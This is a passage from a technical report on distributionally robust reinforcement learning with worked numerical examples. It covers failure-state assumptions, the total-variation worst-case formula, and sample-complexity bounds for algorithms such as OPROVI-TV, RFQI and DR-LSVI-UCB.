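Only the last term contains anything the learner cannot find out. The bad state has the lowest value, which is 0.7 with the better action and 0.1 with the worse one. Adding the first step's reward of 1 gives totals of 2.58 and 2.46, as before.

Under the failure-state assumption, min V is 0, and so is the lowest value under the weaker assumption of vanishing minimal value. The formula becomes

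max { (1 − ρ) η − E[(η − V)₊] }.

The only expectation left is one under the training dynamics. In the example with values 10, 4 and 0, the expression in braces is 3.2 at η = 4, 4.4 at η = 7, 5.6 at η = 10 and 5.2 at η = 12. The maximum is at η = 10, because the adversary takes probability only from the state worth 10:

0.8 × 10 − (0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 6) = 8 − 2.4 = 5.6.

The failure state does not appear in this calculation because its training probability is zero. The learner can do the calculation without having visited the failure state or identified it, as long as it is given that the lowest value is zero.

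A learner does not know the probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 either, but it can estimate them. Suppose it has taken the action 100 times, reaching the state worth 10 57 times and the state worth 4 43 times. It then estimates the worst case as 0.8 × 10 − 0.43 × 6 = 5.42 instead of the true 5.6, and the error tends to shrink as it takes the action more often. It must also estimate the values 10 and 4, but it can reach both states and practise in them.

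This formula sometimes appears with ρ/2 in place of ρ. An earlier version of the paper by Lu and colleagues used ρ/2, which He and colleagues trace to a formula borrowed from work that used a different distance. That distance omits the factor of ½ in the definition of total variation, so it is twice as large. Using ρ/2 in the example would give 0.9 × 10 − 2.4 = 6.6, the worst case for an adversary that can move only 0.1 of probability.

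### An equivalent adversary that adds no new states

Lu and colleagues also show that the same worst case can come from an adversary that never introduces a new next state. Let B be the set of distributions Q over next states that satisfy

Q(s′) ≤ P⁰(s′ | s, a) / (1 − ρ), for every s′.

An adversary restricted to B can raise a training probability by a factor of at most 1/(1 − ρ). It cannot use a state with a training probability of zero at all. If the lowest value is zero, then

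worst case within distance ρ = (1 − ρ) × worst case within B.

The original adversary puts probability ρ on the failure state, where it contributes nothing to the expected value. The other 1 − ρ remains from the training distribution, and no state has more of it than it had in training. Dividing these remaining probabilities by 1 − ρ makes them add up to 1 and gives a distribution in B. Conversely, multiplying any distribution in B by 1 − ρ and putting the missing ρ on the failure state gives a distribution within distance ρ of the training dynamics. The two adversaries can therefore do equal damage.

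In the example, the factor 1/(1 − ρ) is 1.25, so the new adversary can raise 0.6 to at most 0.75 and 0.4 to at most 0.5. It does the most damage by putting 0.5 on the state worth 4, which leaves 0.5 for the state worth 10. The expected value is then 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 10 = 7, and multiplying by 0.8 gives 5.6.

The 7 is also the average of the lowest 80% of outcomes in training. Out of 100 typical outcomes, 40 are worth 4 and 60 are worth 10. The lowest 80 are the 40 worth 4 and 40 of the 60 worth 10, which average 7. The agent therefore plans as if the best fifth of outcomes at each step turned into a permanent breakdown.

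In finance, the average of the worst share of outcomes is known as conditional value at risk. Deng, Khan and Zou (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, define it for a share τ as

CVaR(V) = max { η − E[(η − V)₊] / τ }, with the maximum over all numbers η.

With τ = 1 − ρ, multiplying this by 1 − ρ gives the simplified dual formula. Deng and colleagues also describe the set B, with 1/τ as the limit on the ratio, and use it to treat their problem as a robust one. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) made the connection between risk and robustness earlier, using the known result that conditional value at risk is a worst-case expectation over reweighted probabilities. Its outcomes are costs, so the worst ones are the highest.

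Without the assumption, an additional term appears. The general formula in *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), which is also stated for costs, becomes for rewards

worst case = ρ × min V + (1 − ρ) × CVaR(V).

The first term depends only on the value of the worst state anywhere, and the second depends only on outcomes that occur in training. If the third state in the example were worth 3 instead of 0, the worst case would be 0.2 × 3 + 5.6 = 6.2. A learner that had never seen this state and did not know its value could not calculate the first term, however long it trained.

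### What happens over a whole episode

The factor 1 − ρ applies at every step, so it compounds. Lu and colleagues show that the robust value of a policy stays the same if one multiplies the reward at step h by (1 − ρ)ʰ⁻¹ and restricts the adversary to the set B at each step.

This discount is necessary because the restricted adversary can still make rare states common by acting repeatedly. Suppose the agent reaches some state only if an event with probability 0.8 happens at each of 100 steps. In training, this occurs about once in five billion episodes. An adversary that can multiply probabilities by 1.25 can make each event certain, so the agent reaches the state in every episode. But rewards after those 100 steps count for only 0.8¹⁰⁰ of their size, which is the probability of reaching the state in training. In general, the adversary can raise the probability of a path of n steps by a factor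 of at most 1/(1 − ρ)ⁿ, and the discount multiplies the rewards that follow by (1 − ρ)ⁿ. These factors cancel, so mistakes in states that are rare in training still have little effect on the worst-case return.

If the discount is removed and the adversary keeps the same power, learning can again require exponentially many episodes. Deng and colleagues cite a lower bound that Du and coauthors proved in 2022 for agents that maximise conditional value at risk at each step of an episode. The amount of data grows as 1/τᴴ⁻¹, where τ is the share of outcomes counted and H is the number of steps. For τ = 0.8 and 100 steps, this factor is about four billion. Forbidding new next states is therefore not enough to make learning efficient in long tasks.

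The same balance determines which problems Lu and colleagues can solve by adding a failure state. They start with an adversary restricted to B and rewards discounted by γʰ⁻¹, and construct a task with an added failure state and a total variation radius of ρ. In the new task, they multiply the original reward at step h by

(γ / (1 − ρ))ʰ⁻¹.

The failure state already discounts by 1 − ρ per step, so this factor brings the total discount to γ. The construction requires γ ≤ 1 − ρ, since otherwise the new rewards could exceed 1 and grow exponentially with h. For rare states, this condition means the discount is at least as strong as the adversary's power to make a path more likely.

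Deng and colleagues find the same threshold with a generative model, where reaching rare states is not a problem. Their algorithm needs at most about SA / ((1 − γ)⁴ τ² ε²) samples in general. When γ ≤ τ, this bound falls to SA / ((1 − γ)³ ε²), the same as for ordinary reinforcement learning.

These results concern risk at each step, which differs from the risk of the total reward. Chow and colleagues proved that the conditional value at risk of an episode's total cost also equals a worst-case expected cost, but for an adversary with one budget for the whole episode. The factors by which it raises the probabilities of the steps along a path, multiplied together, may not exceed the budget. With a budget of 1.25, it could make one step 1.25 times as likely or spread smaller increases over several steps. In the per-step version, the adversary can use the full factor at every step, so over ten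 steps it can make a path 1.25¹⁰ ≈ 9.3 times as likely. Chow and colleagues consider this version very conservative. Deng and colleagues consider its caution an advantage where safety matters, because it discourages the agent from entering catastrophic states at any point, whereas a policy that limits only the risk of the total may accept such states if the overall risk is tolerable. The robust value in a task with a failure state follows the per-step version, because rectangularity lets the adversary use its full radius at every step.

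## An algorithm for small state spaces and its guarantees

When some state has a robust value of zero, the worst case depends only on the training dynamics, which an agent can estimate by practising. Lu and colleagues used this fact to build a learning algorithm, OPROVI-TV (optimistic robust value iteration for total variation sets). It assumes vanishing minimal value, so it covers every task with a failure state.

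The algorithm keeps a separate count for every step, state and action, so it suits only tasks with few enough states to list. It can't handle the walking robot, whose readings have 10⁴⁵ possible combinations. The examples below use a task with H = 20 steps, S = 50 states and A = 4 actions, which needs 4,000 counts.

### One episode

Before each episode, the agent estimates the training dynamics from how often each next state occurred in all earlier episodes. If it has never tried an action in a given state at a given step, it assigns every next state the same probability, 1/S.

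The agent then plans backwards from the last step, as in the robust Bellman equation, but it calculates two values for each action. The upper estimate should be at least the best robust value, and the lower estimate should be at most the robust value of the policy the agent is about to play:

upperₕ(s, a) = min { Rₕ(s, a) + W(upperₕ₊₁) + bonusₕ(s, a), min(H, 1/ρ) }

lowerₕ(s, a) = max { Rₕ(s, a) + W(lowerₕ₊₁) − bonusₕ(s, a), 0 }

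Here W is the simplified dual formula from the previous section, calculated with the estimated probabilities. Its maximum over η always occurs where η equals the value of some possible next state, so a program only has to try those values. The bonus accounts for uncertainty and shrinks as the agent gathers data.

In each state, the agent chooses the action with the highest upper estimate. The two estimates for that action become the state's upper and lower values, which the agent uses to compute estimates for the previous step. Once it has chosen an action for every state and step, it plays the episode in the training environment and records the H transitions it observes. After K episodes, the algorithm returns one of the K policies at random.

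Choosing by the upper estimate makes the agent explore. Suppose it knows one action well, with estimates of 5.8 and 6.2, and another poorly, with estimates of 3 and 7. It tries the second. If that action is worth nearly 7, the agent has found something better. If not, further attempts bring the upper estimate down until it falls below 6.2, and the agent returns to the first action. The agent uses the lower estimates only to calculate the bonus.

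### The four parts of the bonus

The bonus for a state and action at step h is

√(c₁ℓ · Var / N) + 2 E[upper − lower] / H + c₂ℓ · H²S / N + 1/√K.

N is the number of earlier visits, or 1 if there were none. Under the estimated dynamics, Var is the variance of the midpoint between the next state's upper and lower values, and E[upper − lower] is the average gap between them. c₁ and c₂ are constants, and ℓ is a logarithm that grows with the size of the task, the number of episodes and the required confidence.

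The square root is the usual margin of error for an average. If the next state was worth 4 in 60 of 100 attempts and 2 in the other 40, the variance is 0.96 and the margin is √(0.96/100) ≈ 0.1, leaving out the constant and the logarithm. The agent calculates the variance using the midpoint because it does not know the best robust value, which would be ideal.

The average-gap term allows for errors in the midpoint and vanishes as the upper and lower values approach each other. Dividing by H keeps these allowances from growing too large as they accumulate over H steps.

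The H²S/N part is needed because the agent calculates the next state's upper and lower values from the same records as the probabilities. The usual margin of error requires values that do not depend on the sample, so Lu and colleagues bound the error in each of the S probabilities separately and add the bounds. This part shrinks as 1/N, faster than the square-root part, but starts much larger. In the example, H²S is 20,000, so this part is still 200 after 100 visits. With a variance of 0.96, it remains the larger of the two until about 400 million visits.

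The last part, 1/√K, accounts for the values of η between the points of a fine grid, since the proof checks the accuracy of the estimates only at those points.

### Why values stop at 1/ρ

No upper estimate may exceed min(H, 1/ρ). The limit H is obvious, since an episode has H rewards of at most 1. The limit 1/ρ comes from the adversary. Let Mₕ be the highest robust value of any state at step h. The agent earns at most 1 at that step, and the adversary can then send it to a state worth nothing with probability ρ. Therefore

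Mₕ ≤ 1 + (1 − ρ) Mₕ₊₁.

Working back from the last step gives

M₁ ≤ 1 + (1 − ρ) + … + (1 − ρ)ᴴ⁻¹ = (1 − (1 − ρ)ᴴ) / ρ,

which is never more than 1/ρ. With 20 steps and a radius of 0.1, the exact limit is 8.8, and the algorithm uses the simpler figure of 10.

In tasks without a zero-value state, the same reasoning bounds only the difference between the highest and lowest values. Shi and colleagues first used this bound for discounted tasks. Under the vanishing minimal value assumption, the lowest value is 0, so the bound applies to the values themselves.

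### How many episodes the agent needs

Lu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the robust regret after K episodes is at most of order

√(min(H, 1/ρ) · H²SAK),

up to logarithmic factors. The number of episodes needed for an ε-optimal policy is therefore at most of order

min(H, 1/ρ) · H²SA / ε².

For the example task, leaving out constants and logarithms, this gives:

| Radius ρ | Cap on values | Episodes | Largest ε in the stated range |
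|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 1.6 million/ε² | 1 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 800,000/ε² | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 160,000/ε² | 0.1 |

The last column reflects a condition in the theorem, which holds for ε up to a constant times min(1, 1/(ρH)). The proof appears to support only a narrower range. Besides the main term, its regret bound contains a term of order H³S²A, which comes from the H²S/N part of the bonus and grows with K only through logarithms. This term is 80 million in the example. Keeping its average per episode below ε takes about H³S²A/ε episodes, so the counts in the table are enough only when ε is below about min(1, 1/(ρH))/S, which in the example is a range 50 times narrower than the stated one. At ρ = 0 and ε = 1, the table gives 1.6 million episodes, but the proof requires about 80 million.

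The constants are also large. The proof multiplies them by 1 + 12/H at every step to allow for accumulating errors, or by about 12,000 over 20 steps. The algorithm may well learn faster than the proof guarantees, so the counts are more useful for comparing tasks than for predicting training times.

### Why the bound holds

The proof begins by showing that the estimates do what they should. With high probability, in every state and at every step,

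lower value ≤ robust value of the policy ≤ best robust value ≤ upper value.

This is true after the last step, where all four values are 0. The bonus is large enough that if it is true at one step, it is also true at the step before. In each episode, the policy therefore falls short of the best robust value by at most the gap between the upper and lower values of the starting state.

The assumption of a zero-value state enters when the proof bounds this gap. Under the simplified formula, if the values of the next states rise, W rises by at most their average increase under the training dynamics. This gives

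gapₕ(s, a) ≤ 4 × bonusₕ(s, a) + expected gap at the next state in training.

The general formula also depends on the lowest value among all states, including unseen ones. It would add ρ times the difference between the lowest upper value and the lowest lower value, and this difference may never shrink.

In the hard task from earlier in the report, with ρ = 0.2, for example, the agent never visits the bad state, so that state's upper value stays at the cap of 3 and its lower value at 0. With the general formula, the starting state's upper value would approach 3 and its lower value 2.44, and more training would not close the gap. If the task also has a failure state, the simplified formula is correct, and both values approach 2.44. The bad state's upper value is still 3, but this has no effect because the agent never reaches that state in training.

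Applying the inequality at every step bounds the gap at the start by a constant times the expected sum of bonuses over an episode in the training environment. The agent then plays such an episode with the same policy, so each visit that adds a bonus also raises N, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. By contrast, He and colleagues, who do not assume a failure state, sum the bonuses under the worst-case dynamics and then need a separate condition to relate this sum to real visits.

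What remains is to add up the bonuses, and for large K the main part is √(Var/N). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of these terms is at most

√(sum of all Var × sum of all 1/N).

For one step, state and action, the values of 1/N over successive visits are 1, 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, which add up to about log K. There are HSA such combinations, so the second sum is of order HSA, ignoring the logarithm. The first sum is at most of order H · min(H, 1/ρ) per episode, or K times that over K episodes. Multiplying the two sums and taking the square root gives the regret bound.

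To limit the sum of the variances, Lu and colleagues compare the squares of the robust values at successive steps. At each step, the variance is at most the expected increase in the squared value from this step to the next, plus 2 · min(H, 1/ρ). Over the whole episode, the increases sum to the square after the last step, which is zero, minus the square at the start, so they cannot raise the total. The total is therefore at most 2H · min(H, 1/ρ), which is 400 in the example with ρ = 0.1. Bounding each step separately would give only H · min(H, 1/ρ)².

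### Why a larger radius makes learning easier

With a radius of 0.5, no robust value exceeds 2, so two next states can differ in value by at most 2, compared with almost 20 at a radius of 0. An error in estimating where an action leads therefore has little effect on the estimated value, and the agent needs fewer attempts to average out the noise. This reduction begins only when the radius exceeds 1/H, which is 0.05 in the example, because below that the episode length limits values more tightly than the radius does.

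A larger radius increased the regret in the hard task, but there the additional probability went to a state where the agent's choice mattered.

Part of the reduction comes from holding ε fixed while the values shrink as the radius grows. An error of 0.1 is 0.5% of the highest possible value when the radius is 0, and 5% when it is 0.5.

For long tasks, the true saving is larger than the bound implies. The bound grows as H² even when the radius is large, although later rewards then add almost nothing to the robust value. With ρ = 0.5, rewards after step 10 add at most 0.5¹⁰ × 2 ≈ 0.002 to the robust value of any policy, so an agent can treat the task as if it ended there and lose at most 0.002. By the same formula, it then needs 40,000/ε² episodes, compared with 160,000/ε² for the full 20 steps. For a task of 1,000 steps, the bound would be 400 million/ε² episodes, while an agent that ignores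 everything after step 10 would still need only 40,000/ε².

### Comparison with other settings

With a radius of 0, the bound on the number of episodes becomes H³SA/ε², which matches the known lower bound for ordinary reinforcement learning by interaction, up to logarithmic factors. *Provably Near-Optimal Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning in Online Settings* (Ghosh, Atia and Wang, 2025) makes the same comparison using regret. UCB-VI, a standard algorithm for ordinary learning by interaction, has a regret of order √(H³SAK), and OPROVI-TV achieves nearly the same. This holds for every ordinary task, since adding a failure state does not change the task.

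For positive radii the comparison is less even, because the robust guarantee covers only tasks with vanishing minimal value. Ghosh and colleagues object that failure-state assumptions "greatly simplify the problem" by making the worst-case shifts predictable. That is a fair description of the proof, and the low episode counts are not evidence that robust learning by interaction is easy in general.

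The bound for generative models by Shi and colleagues, given earlier, has the same form if H stands for 1/(1 − γ), but it is measured in single transitions instead of episodes. With ρ = 0.1, the example task needs 800,000/ε² episodes, or 16 million/ε² transitions, which is 20 times the bound for a generative model. This factor may come from the difference in settings rather than from exploration. Lu and colleagues allow the dynamics to change from step to step, so the agent has to learn 20 sets of transition probabilities, while the setting of Shi and colleagues has only one.

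The generative-model guarantee also applies to a wider range of accuracies, with ε up to √min(H, 1/ρ). Earlier upper bounds for that setting grew with S² instead of S, which would mean 50 times as many samples in the example.

Shi and colleagues also proved a matching lower bound. They constructed pairs of tasks on which any method with substantially fewer samples has at least a one-in-eight chance of missing the target accuracy in one of the two. Lu and colleagues call their own sample complexity near-optimal and note that it matches this result. But the lower bound concerns robust tasks in general, where even the worst state may have a high value. It cannot hold for long tasks with vanishing minimal value and a large radius, because the shortcut of ignoring late rewards would need fewer samples than the bound requires. The bound for OPROVI-TV is therefore near-optimal at ρ = 0 but can be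 far from optimal when H is much larger than 1/ρ.

Panaganti and colleagues also assumed a failure state, but their agent learns from a fixed dataset. According to Lu and colleagues' comparison, this offline method needs on the order of H⁴SA/(ρ²ε²) records, multiplied by a factor for how well the data cover the task. This bound also falls as the radius grows, but it becomes infinite as the radius approaches 0, where the problem is ordinary reinforcement learning. The bound for OPROVI-TV stays finite there. *Sample-Efficient Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Online Interaction* later extends the work to several agents. Its regret bound depends on H, S, K and the smallest radius in the same way, with the number of joint actions in place of A.

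### Using an artificial failure state for another problem

OPROVI-TV also solves the discounted tasks from the previous section, which have no failure state. In these tasks, the adversary can multiply training probabilities by at most 1/(1 − ρ), and the discount factor γ is at most 1 − ρ. Lu and colleagues first convert each task into one with a failure state, as described in that section.

The conversion requires no change to the training environment, because no training transition leads to the new failure state and an agent that starts elsewhere would never reach it. The agent runs OPROVI-TV on the data it collects in the original environment as if the failure state existed.

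A single step shows why this works. Let ρ = 0.2 and γ = 0.6. Suppose an action at step 1 leads to a state with reward 1 with probability 0.6 and to a state with reward 0.5 with probability 0.4, and the episode ends after step 2. In the original problem, the adversary can raise the probability of the poorer state from 0.4 to 0.5. The discounted worst case is

0.6 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.45.

In the converted problem, the rewards at step 2 are multiplied by γ/(1 − ρ) = 0.75, which makes them 0.75 and 0.375. The adversary moves 0.2 of probability from the better state to the failure state, and the worst case is

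0.4 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.375 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.45.

Lu and colleagues prove by backward induction that this equality holds for every policy over a whole episode. The regret is therefore the same in both problems, and its bound is again of order √(min(H, 1/ρ) · H²SAK). The failure state is used only in the calculation and the proof.

The bound does not depend on γ, because the algorithm uses only the fact that the rescaled rewards are at most 1. Lu and colleagues note that a tighter cap would improve the bound. With γ = 0.6, for example, no discounted total can exceed 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5, while the standard cap for a radius of 0.2 is 5.

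## Large state spaces and several agents

OPROVI-TV suits only tasks with few enough states to list. For larger tasks, such as training the walking robot, engineers use function approximation. They choose a formula, often a neural network, that turns the readings into an estimated value, and training adjusts its parameters. Experience in one state then also changes the estimates for similar states.

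The robust calculation is difficult in large state spaces even with unlimited data, because the general formula for the worst case contains min V, the lowest value of any state. A program can find this minimum among 50 states by comparing 50 numbers, but if a neural network estimates the values, the program would have to search all possible inputs. It might then select a combination of sensor readings that no real robot could produce, for which the network's output is meaningless.

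Panaganti and colleagues introduced the failure state in 2022 so that min V could be set to 0 without searching for it. Their agent learned from a fixed dataset, so it never had to explore. The assumption's importance for exploration became clear only later, in work by Lu and colleagues.

### Robust Fitted Q-Iteration

Panaganti and colleagues' algorithm, Robust Fitted Q-Iteration (RFQI), extends fitted Q-iteration (FQI), an ordinary offline method. Both start with an estimate of zero for every state and action and improve the estimates in rounds, using the same N records (s, a, r, s′) each time. V(s′) is the current estimate of the best value obtainable from s′.

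The simplified dual formula needs a threshold η for every state-action pair, which is again too many to find one by one. RFQI therefore learns a function g(s, a) that returns the threshold. It chooses g to minimise the average over all records of

(g(s, a) − V(s′))₊ − (1 − ρ) g(s, a).

This is the simplified dual formula with its sign reversed. If g is flexible enough to take any value at each pair, minimising the average also minimises each pair's term, so a single fit replaces a separate search for every pair. The best threshold is the (1 − ρ) quantile of the next state's value, so with a radius of 0.2, g learns the 80th percentile.

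The second half of the round fits a new estimate by least squares to the targets

r + γ [(1 − ρ) g(s, a) − (g(s, a) − V(s′))₊].

In the earlier example, an action leads to a state worth 10 with probability 0.6 and to a state worth 4 with probability 0.4. The radius is 0.2 and the threshold is 10. With a reward of 1 and γ = 0.99, a record that ends in the better state has the target 1 + 0.99 × 8 = 8.92, and one that ends in the poorer state has the target 1 + 0.99 × (8 − 6) = 2.98. Least squares gives their weighted average, 0.6 × 8.92 + 0.4 × 2.98 = 6.54, which equals the reward plus the discounted worst case, 1 + 0.99 × 5.6. Ordinary FQI would use the targets 10.9 and 4.96 and get 8.52. After the last round, the policy picks the action with the highest estimate in each state.

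### What the guarantee requires

The guarantee for RFQI rests on three conditions besides the failure state. The data must meet the coverage condition described earlier, with no state-action pair more than √C times rarer than under any policy in training. The functions available for the value estimates must be able to represent the result of a robust Bellman step, up to an error ε₁. The functions available for g must contain a nearly optimal threshold function, up to an error ε₂. With high probability, the policy after n rounds then falls short of the best robust value by at most

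γⁿ/(1 − γ)² + √C (√(6ε₁) + γε₂)/(1 − γ)² + 16/(ρ(1 − γ)³) × √(18 C L/N).

L is the logarithm of the number of candidate functions, adjusted for the required confidence. The first term shrinks with more rounds and the third shrinks with more data, but the second remains if the candidate functions are too simple.

With a failure state, it is enough to cover what policies do in training, which was not enough in the hard task, because the worst case makes no ordinary state more likely than training does. The proof uses this when it carries errors from one round to the next. Since min V is fixed at zero, an error in the next state's value counts only in proportion to how often training leads to that state.

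The bound is far too large to predict anything about the accompanying experiments. With γ = 0.99, ρ = 0.5 and a million records, its third term exceeds 400,000 even if C is 1 and L is 10, whereas the highest possible return is 100 if no reward exceeds 1.

### Benchmark results from 2022

Panaganti and colleagues tested RFQI on three small simulated tasks, all standard benchmarks at the time. In CartPole, the agent balances a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. Hopper is a one-legged robot and Half-Cheetah a two-legged runner. RFQI and FQI learned from the same records of the unmodified tasks and were then tested on modified versions.

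In CartPole, when 40% of the agent's actions were subject to random disturbance, RFQI earned 75% more than FQI. It did about as well as an earlier robust method that had practised in several versions of the task, whereas RFQI had data from only one. The results for the other two robots include these:

| Robot | Change to the task | FQI | RFQI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | foot joint stiffness raised from 0 to 15 | 1,400 | 3,200 |
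| Hopper | joint damping changed by 30% | 1,400 | 3,000 |
| Half-Cheetah | one body setting changed by more than 50% | 4,300 | 5,500 |

However, RFQI and FQI performed alike when the tests changed Hopper's motor range or thigh stiffness, or Half-Cheetah's joint damping or friction. Panaganti and colleagues suspect that the records contained too little information about the effects of these settings. They also tried radii from 0.2 to 0.6 and kept the best, which was 0.5 for CartPole and Hopper and 0.3 for Half-Cheetah. This favours RFQI somewhat, since FQI has no radius to tune. An engineer who does not know how the real task will differ also cannot choose the radius this way.

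### Transitions built from a few factors

Neural networks are hard to analyse, so most theory for large state spaces uses linear models. Liu and Xu describe each state-action pair by d known numbers φ₁(s, a), …, φ_d(s, a), called features, which are never negative and add up to 1. The features are the weights in a mixture of d distributions over next states, called factors, which the learner does not know:

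P(s′ | s, a) = Σ φᵢ(s, a) μᵢ(s′), summed over i = 1, …, d.

Rewards are weighted sums of the same features, Σ φᵢ(s, a) θᵢ. A robot might have one factor distribution for firm footing and another for slippery footing, and each step on each kind of ground would mix the two in different proportions. Even if there are billions of state-action pairs, the learner has to learn only these two distributions.

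A d-rectangular uncertainty set lets the adversary change each factor by up to the radius ρ. Suppose firm footing leads to a state worth 10 with probability 0.9 and to a state worth 4 with probability 0.1, while slippery footing leads to them with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7. There is also a failure state, and the radius is 0.2. The worst case is 0.7 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 7.4 for firm footing and 0.1 × 10 + 0.7 × 4 = 3.8 for slippery footing. A step that is three quarters firm and one quarter slippery then has the worst case

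0.75 × 7.4 + 0.25 × 3.8 = 6.5.

The robust value of an action is Σ φᵢ(s, a)(θᵢ + νᵢ), where νᵢ is the worst-case expected value of the next state under factor i. This value is linear in the features, and the learner needs only the d numbers νᵢ for each step. An adversary who can move each factor by at most ρ is never stronger than one who can move the mixture itself by ρ, because moving each factor by at most ρ moves the mixture by at most ρ.

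The mixture structure alone makes the robust value linear, but without a failure state each νᵢ also contains min V. The learner would again have to search all states for the lowest value. With a failure state, the simplified formula becomes

νᵢ = max { E[min(V, η)] − ρη }, with the maximum over all η from 0 to H,

where the expectation is under factor i in training. For any fixed η, the training average of min(V, η) is also linear in the features, so ordinary regression on the recorded transitions can estimate it.

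The assumption is still needed when the task has linear structure. Liu, Wang and Xu (2024), in *Upper and Lower Bounds for Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning*, write the hard task of Lu and colleagues as a linear model with five features and conclude that learning is still impossible in general. Their construction gives the two versions of the task different features, but the learner is supposed to know the features, so it could use them to tell the versions apart. The conclusion still holds with a separate feature for each of the four state-action pairs, because the features are then the same in both versions.

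### Learning a linear model by interaction

Liu and Xu's DR-LSVI-UCB was the first algorithm with a guarantee for a robust agent that does its own exploration in a linear model. Before each episode, it works backwards from the last step. At each step, it estimates the training average of min(V, η) by regression and picks the best η for each of the d factors, which gives an estimate of each νᵢ. It then adds an exploration bonus and sets the value of the failure state to zero. During the episode, it plays the action with the highest estimated value.

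The bonus is

β Σ φᵢ(s, a) √((Λ⁻¹)ᵢᵢ), summed over i = 1, …, d,

where β is a constant and Λ is a d × d matrix that summarises the features of all earlier visits at that step. If each state-action pair has a factor to itself, Λ is diagonal, and its entry for a pair is 1 plus the number of visits. The bonus is then β/√(1 + N), much like the one for small state spaces. When pairs share factors, a visit to one pair also reduces the bonus for others.

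The general guarantee also requires that, for every policy and every step, the average of the matrix φφᵀ in training have a smallest eigenvalue of at least some κ > 0. This means that whatever the agent does, it must keep meeting all d factors in sufficiently varied proportions. The average shortfall per episode after K episodes is then at most of order dH²/(κ√K). Since κ cannot exceed 1/d, this bound is at best of order d²H²/√K, which corresponds to about d⁴H⁴/ε² episodes for an ε-optimal policy.

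This condition removes much of the exploration problem, because if every policy meets every factor often enough, the agent hardly needs to choose its actions with exploration in mind. Liu and colleagues compare it to the requirement in offline learning that the data cover everything, and say their proof needs it because a standard lemma for linear models fails here. The condition also fails in simple tasks, such as those with a fixed starting state and a fixed first action. The agent then sees only one set of features at step 1, so κ is zero whenever d is above 1.

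For small state spaces, Liu and Xu prove a bound of order H⁴S³A³/ε² episodes that does not require the condition. For the task with 20 steps, 50 states and 4 actions, this comes to 1.28 trillion/ε², compared with 800,000/ε² for OPROVI-TV at a radius of 0.1. A table is therefore the better choice for an agent with few enough states to list.

### Two small tests, one with options

Liu and Xu first compared DR-LSVI-UCB with its ordinary counterpart, LSVI-UCB, on a task with five states and three steps. One action at the first step gives the best chance of reaching a goal state with a reward of 1 per step. In the changed task, an attempt that would have reached the goal leads instead to the failure state with probability q. LSVI-UCB did better than DR-LSVI-UCB when q was small and much worse when q was moderate or large.

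By their formula, the cautious action becomes better once q exceeds 0.6, 0.5 or 0.4, depending on the version of the task. The robust agent had a radius of 0.5 for the goal factor at the first step and zero everywhere else. The test changed the task at exactly that point, so the agent had advance information about where the change would occur. The starting state was also fixed, so this task does not satisfy the eigenvalue condition.

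The second test used an American put option, which gives its holder the right to sell a share at a fixed price, here 100, at any time before it expires. The share starts between 95 and 105 and rises or falls by 2% at each of up to ten steps. At each step, the agent either waits or exercises the option, which earns 100 minus the share price if that is positive. Both agents trained with a 0.5 chance of a rise and were tested with chances from 0.15 to 0.85. The robust agent's rewards varied less across the tests. It also did better than the ordinary agent when rises, which are bad for the holder of a put option, were much more likely than in training.

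A single decision shows why. Suppose the price is 99 and one more chance to exercise remains. Exercising now earns 1. If the agent waits, the price either rises to 100.98, which makes the option worthless, or falls to 97.02, which makes it worth 2.98. In training, waiting is worth 0.5 × 2.98 = 1.49, so the ordinary agent waits. If the adversary can lower the probability of a fall by 0.2, waiting is worth 0.3 × 2.98 = 0.89, so a robust agent exercises. When the probability of a rise is really 0.85, waiting is worth only 0.45, so the robust agent's choice is right.

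Here the failure state is the exit state that the agent enters after exercising the option, since the agent earns nothing there and cannot leave. The agent normally enters it after collecting its reward, so a state can meet the definition of a failure state without representing a breakdown. In the worst case, however, the adversary can move a waiting agent into the exit state with no payment, as if the option had lapsed.

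### Closer upper and lower bounds

Liu and colleagues keep the failure state and the eigenvalue condition but improve the algorithm. Their method, We-DRIVE-U, gives less weight in the regression to records from transitions with highly variable outcomes. This makes use of the fact that robust values differ by at most 1/ρ. When d is at least H and K is large enough, the average shortfall is at most of order

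dH · min(H, 1/ρ)/√K.

For 20 features, 10 steps and a radius of 0.5, this corresponds to 160,000/ε² episodes, compared with 1.6 billion/ε² for DR-LSVI-UCB. The first figure applies only when the number of episodes, K, is extremely large, because the full bound contains another term, d¹⁵H¹³/K. In this example, that term falls below ε only after about 3 × 10³²/ε episodes.

Liu and colleagues also prove the first lower bound for robust linear models, of order d√H · min(H, 1/ρ)/√K, which is smaller than the upper bound by a factor of √H. As the radius ρ approaches zero, the lower bound matches the known one for ordinary linear models. They conjecture that the upper bound is too high for radii near 1/H and that the lower bound is too low for large radii.

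The second part of the conjecture cannot hold for long tasks that meet all the conditions of the upper bound. As in small state spaces, an agent with a failure state and a large radius can ignore late rewards. It can run We-DRIVE-U on only the first few steps, so the amount of data it needs does not grow with H.

A more practical improvement is that We-DRIVE-U rarely changes its policy. It recomputes the policy only when the determinant of the weighted version of Λ has doubled at some step, which happens less often as data accumulate. This saves computation and helps when each policy change is costly or risky. In the five-state task, We-DRIVE-U changed its policy about 24 times in 200 episodes, while DR-LSVI-UCB changed it in every episode. The proven upper limit for We-DRIVE-U on that task is about 90 changes.

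### General functions and mixed sources of data

*Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ghosh, Atia and Wang, 2025) replaces linear models with an arbitrary set of candidate value functions. Its algorithm, RFL, discards candidates that fit the data poorly. Before each episode, it picks the remaining candidate that predicts the highest return and follows the corresponding policy. If the prediction was too high, the new data tend to rule that candidate out. RFL calculates the worst case by learning a threshold function, as RFQI does.

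The amount of data depends on a quantity called the robust Bellman–Eluder dimension, D. A candidate has a robust Bellman error if its value for a state and action disagrees with what the robust Bellman equation gives from its own values at the next step. D is roughly the largest number of policies one can try in turn such that each exposes an error the earlier ones could not have revealed. For total variation distance, the bound on the number of steps of experience is of order

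H⁵ · min(H, 1/ρ)² · D · L/ε²,

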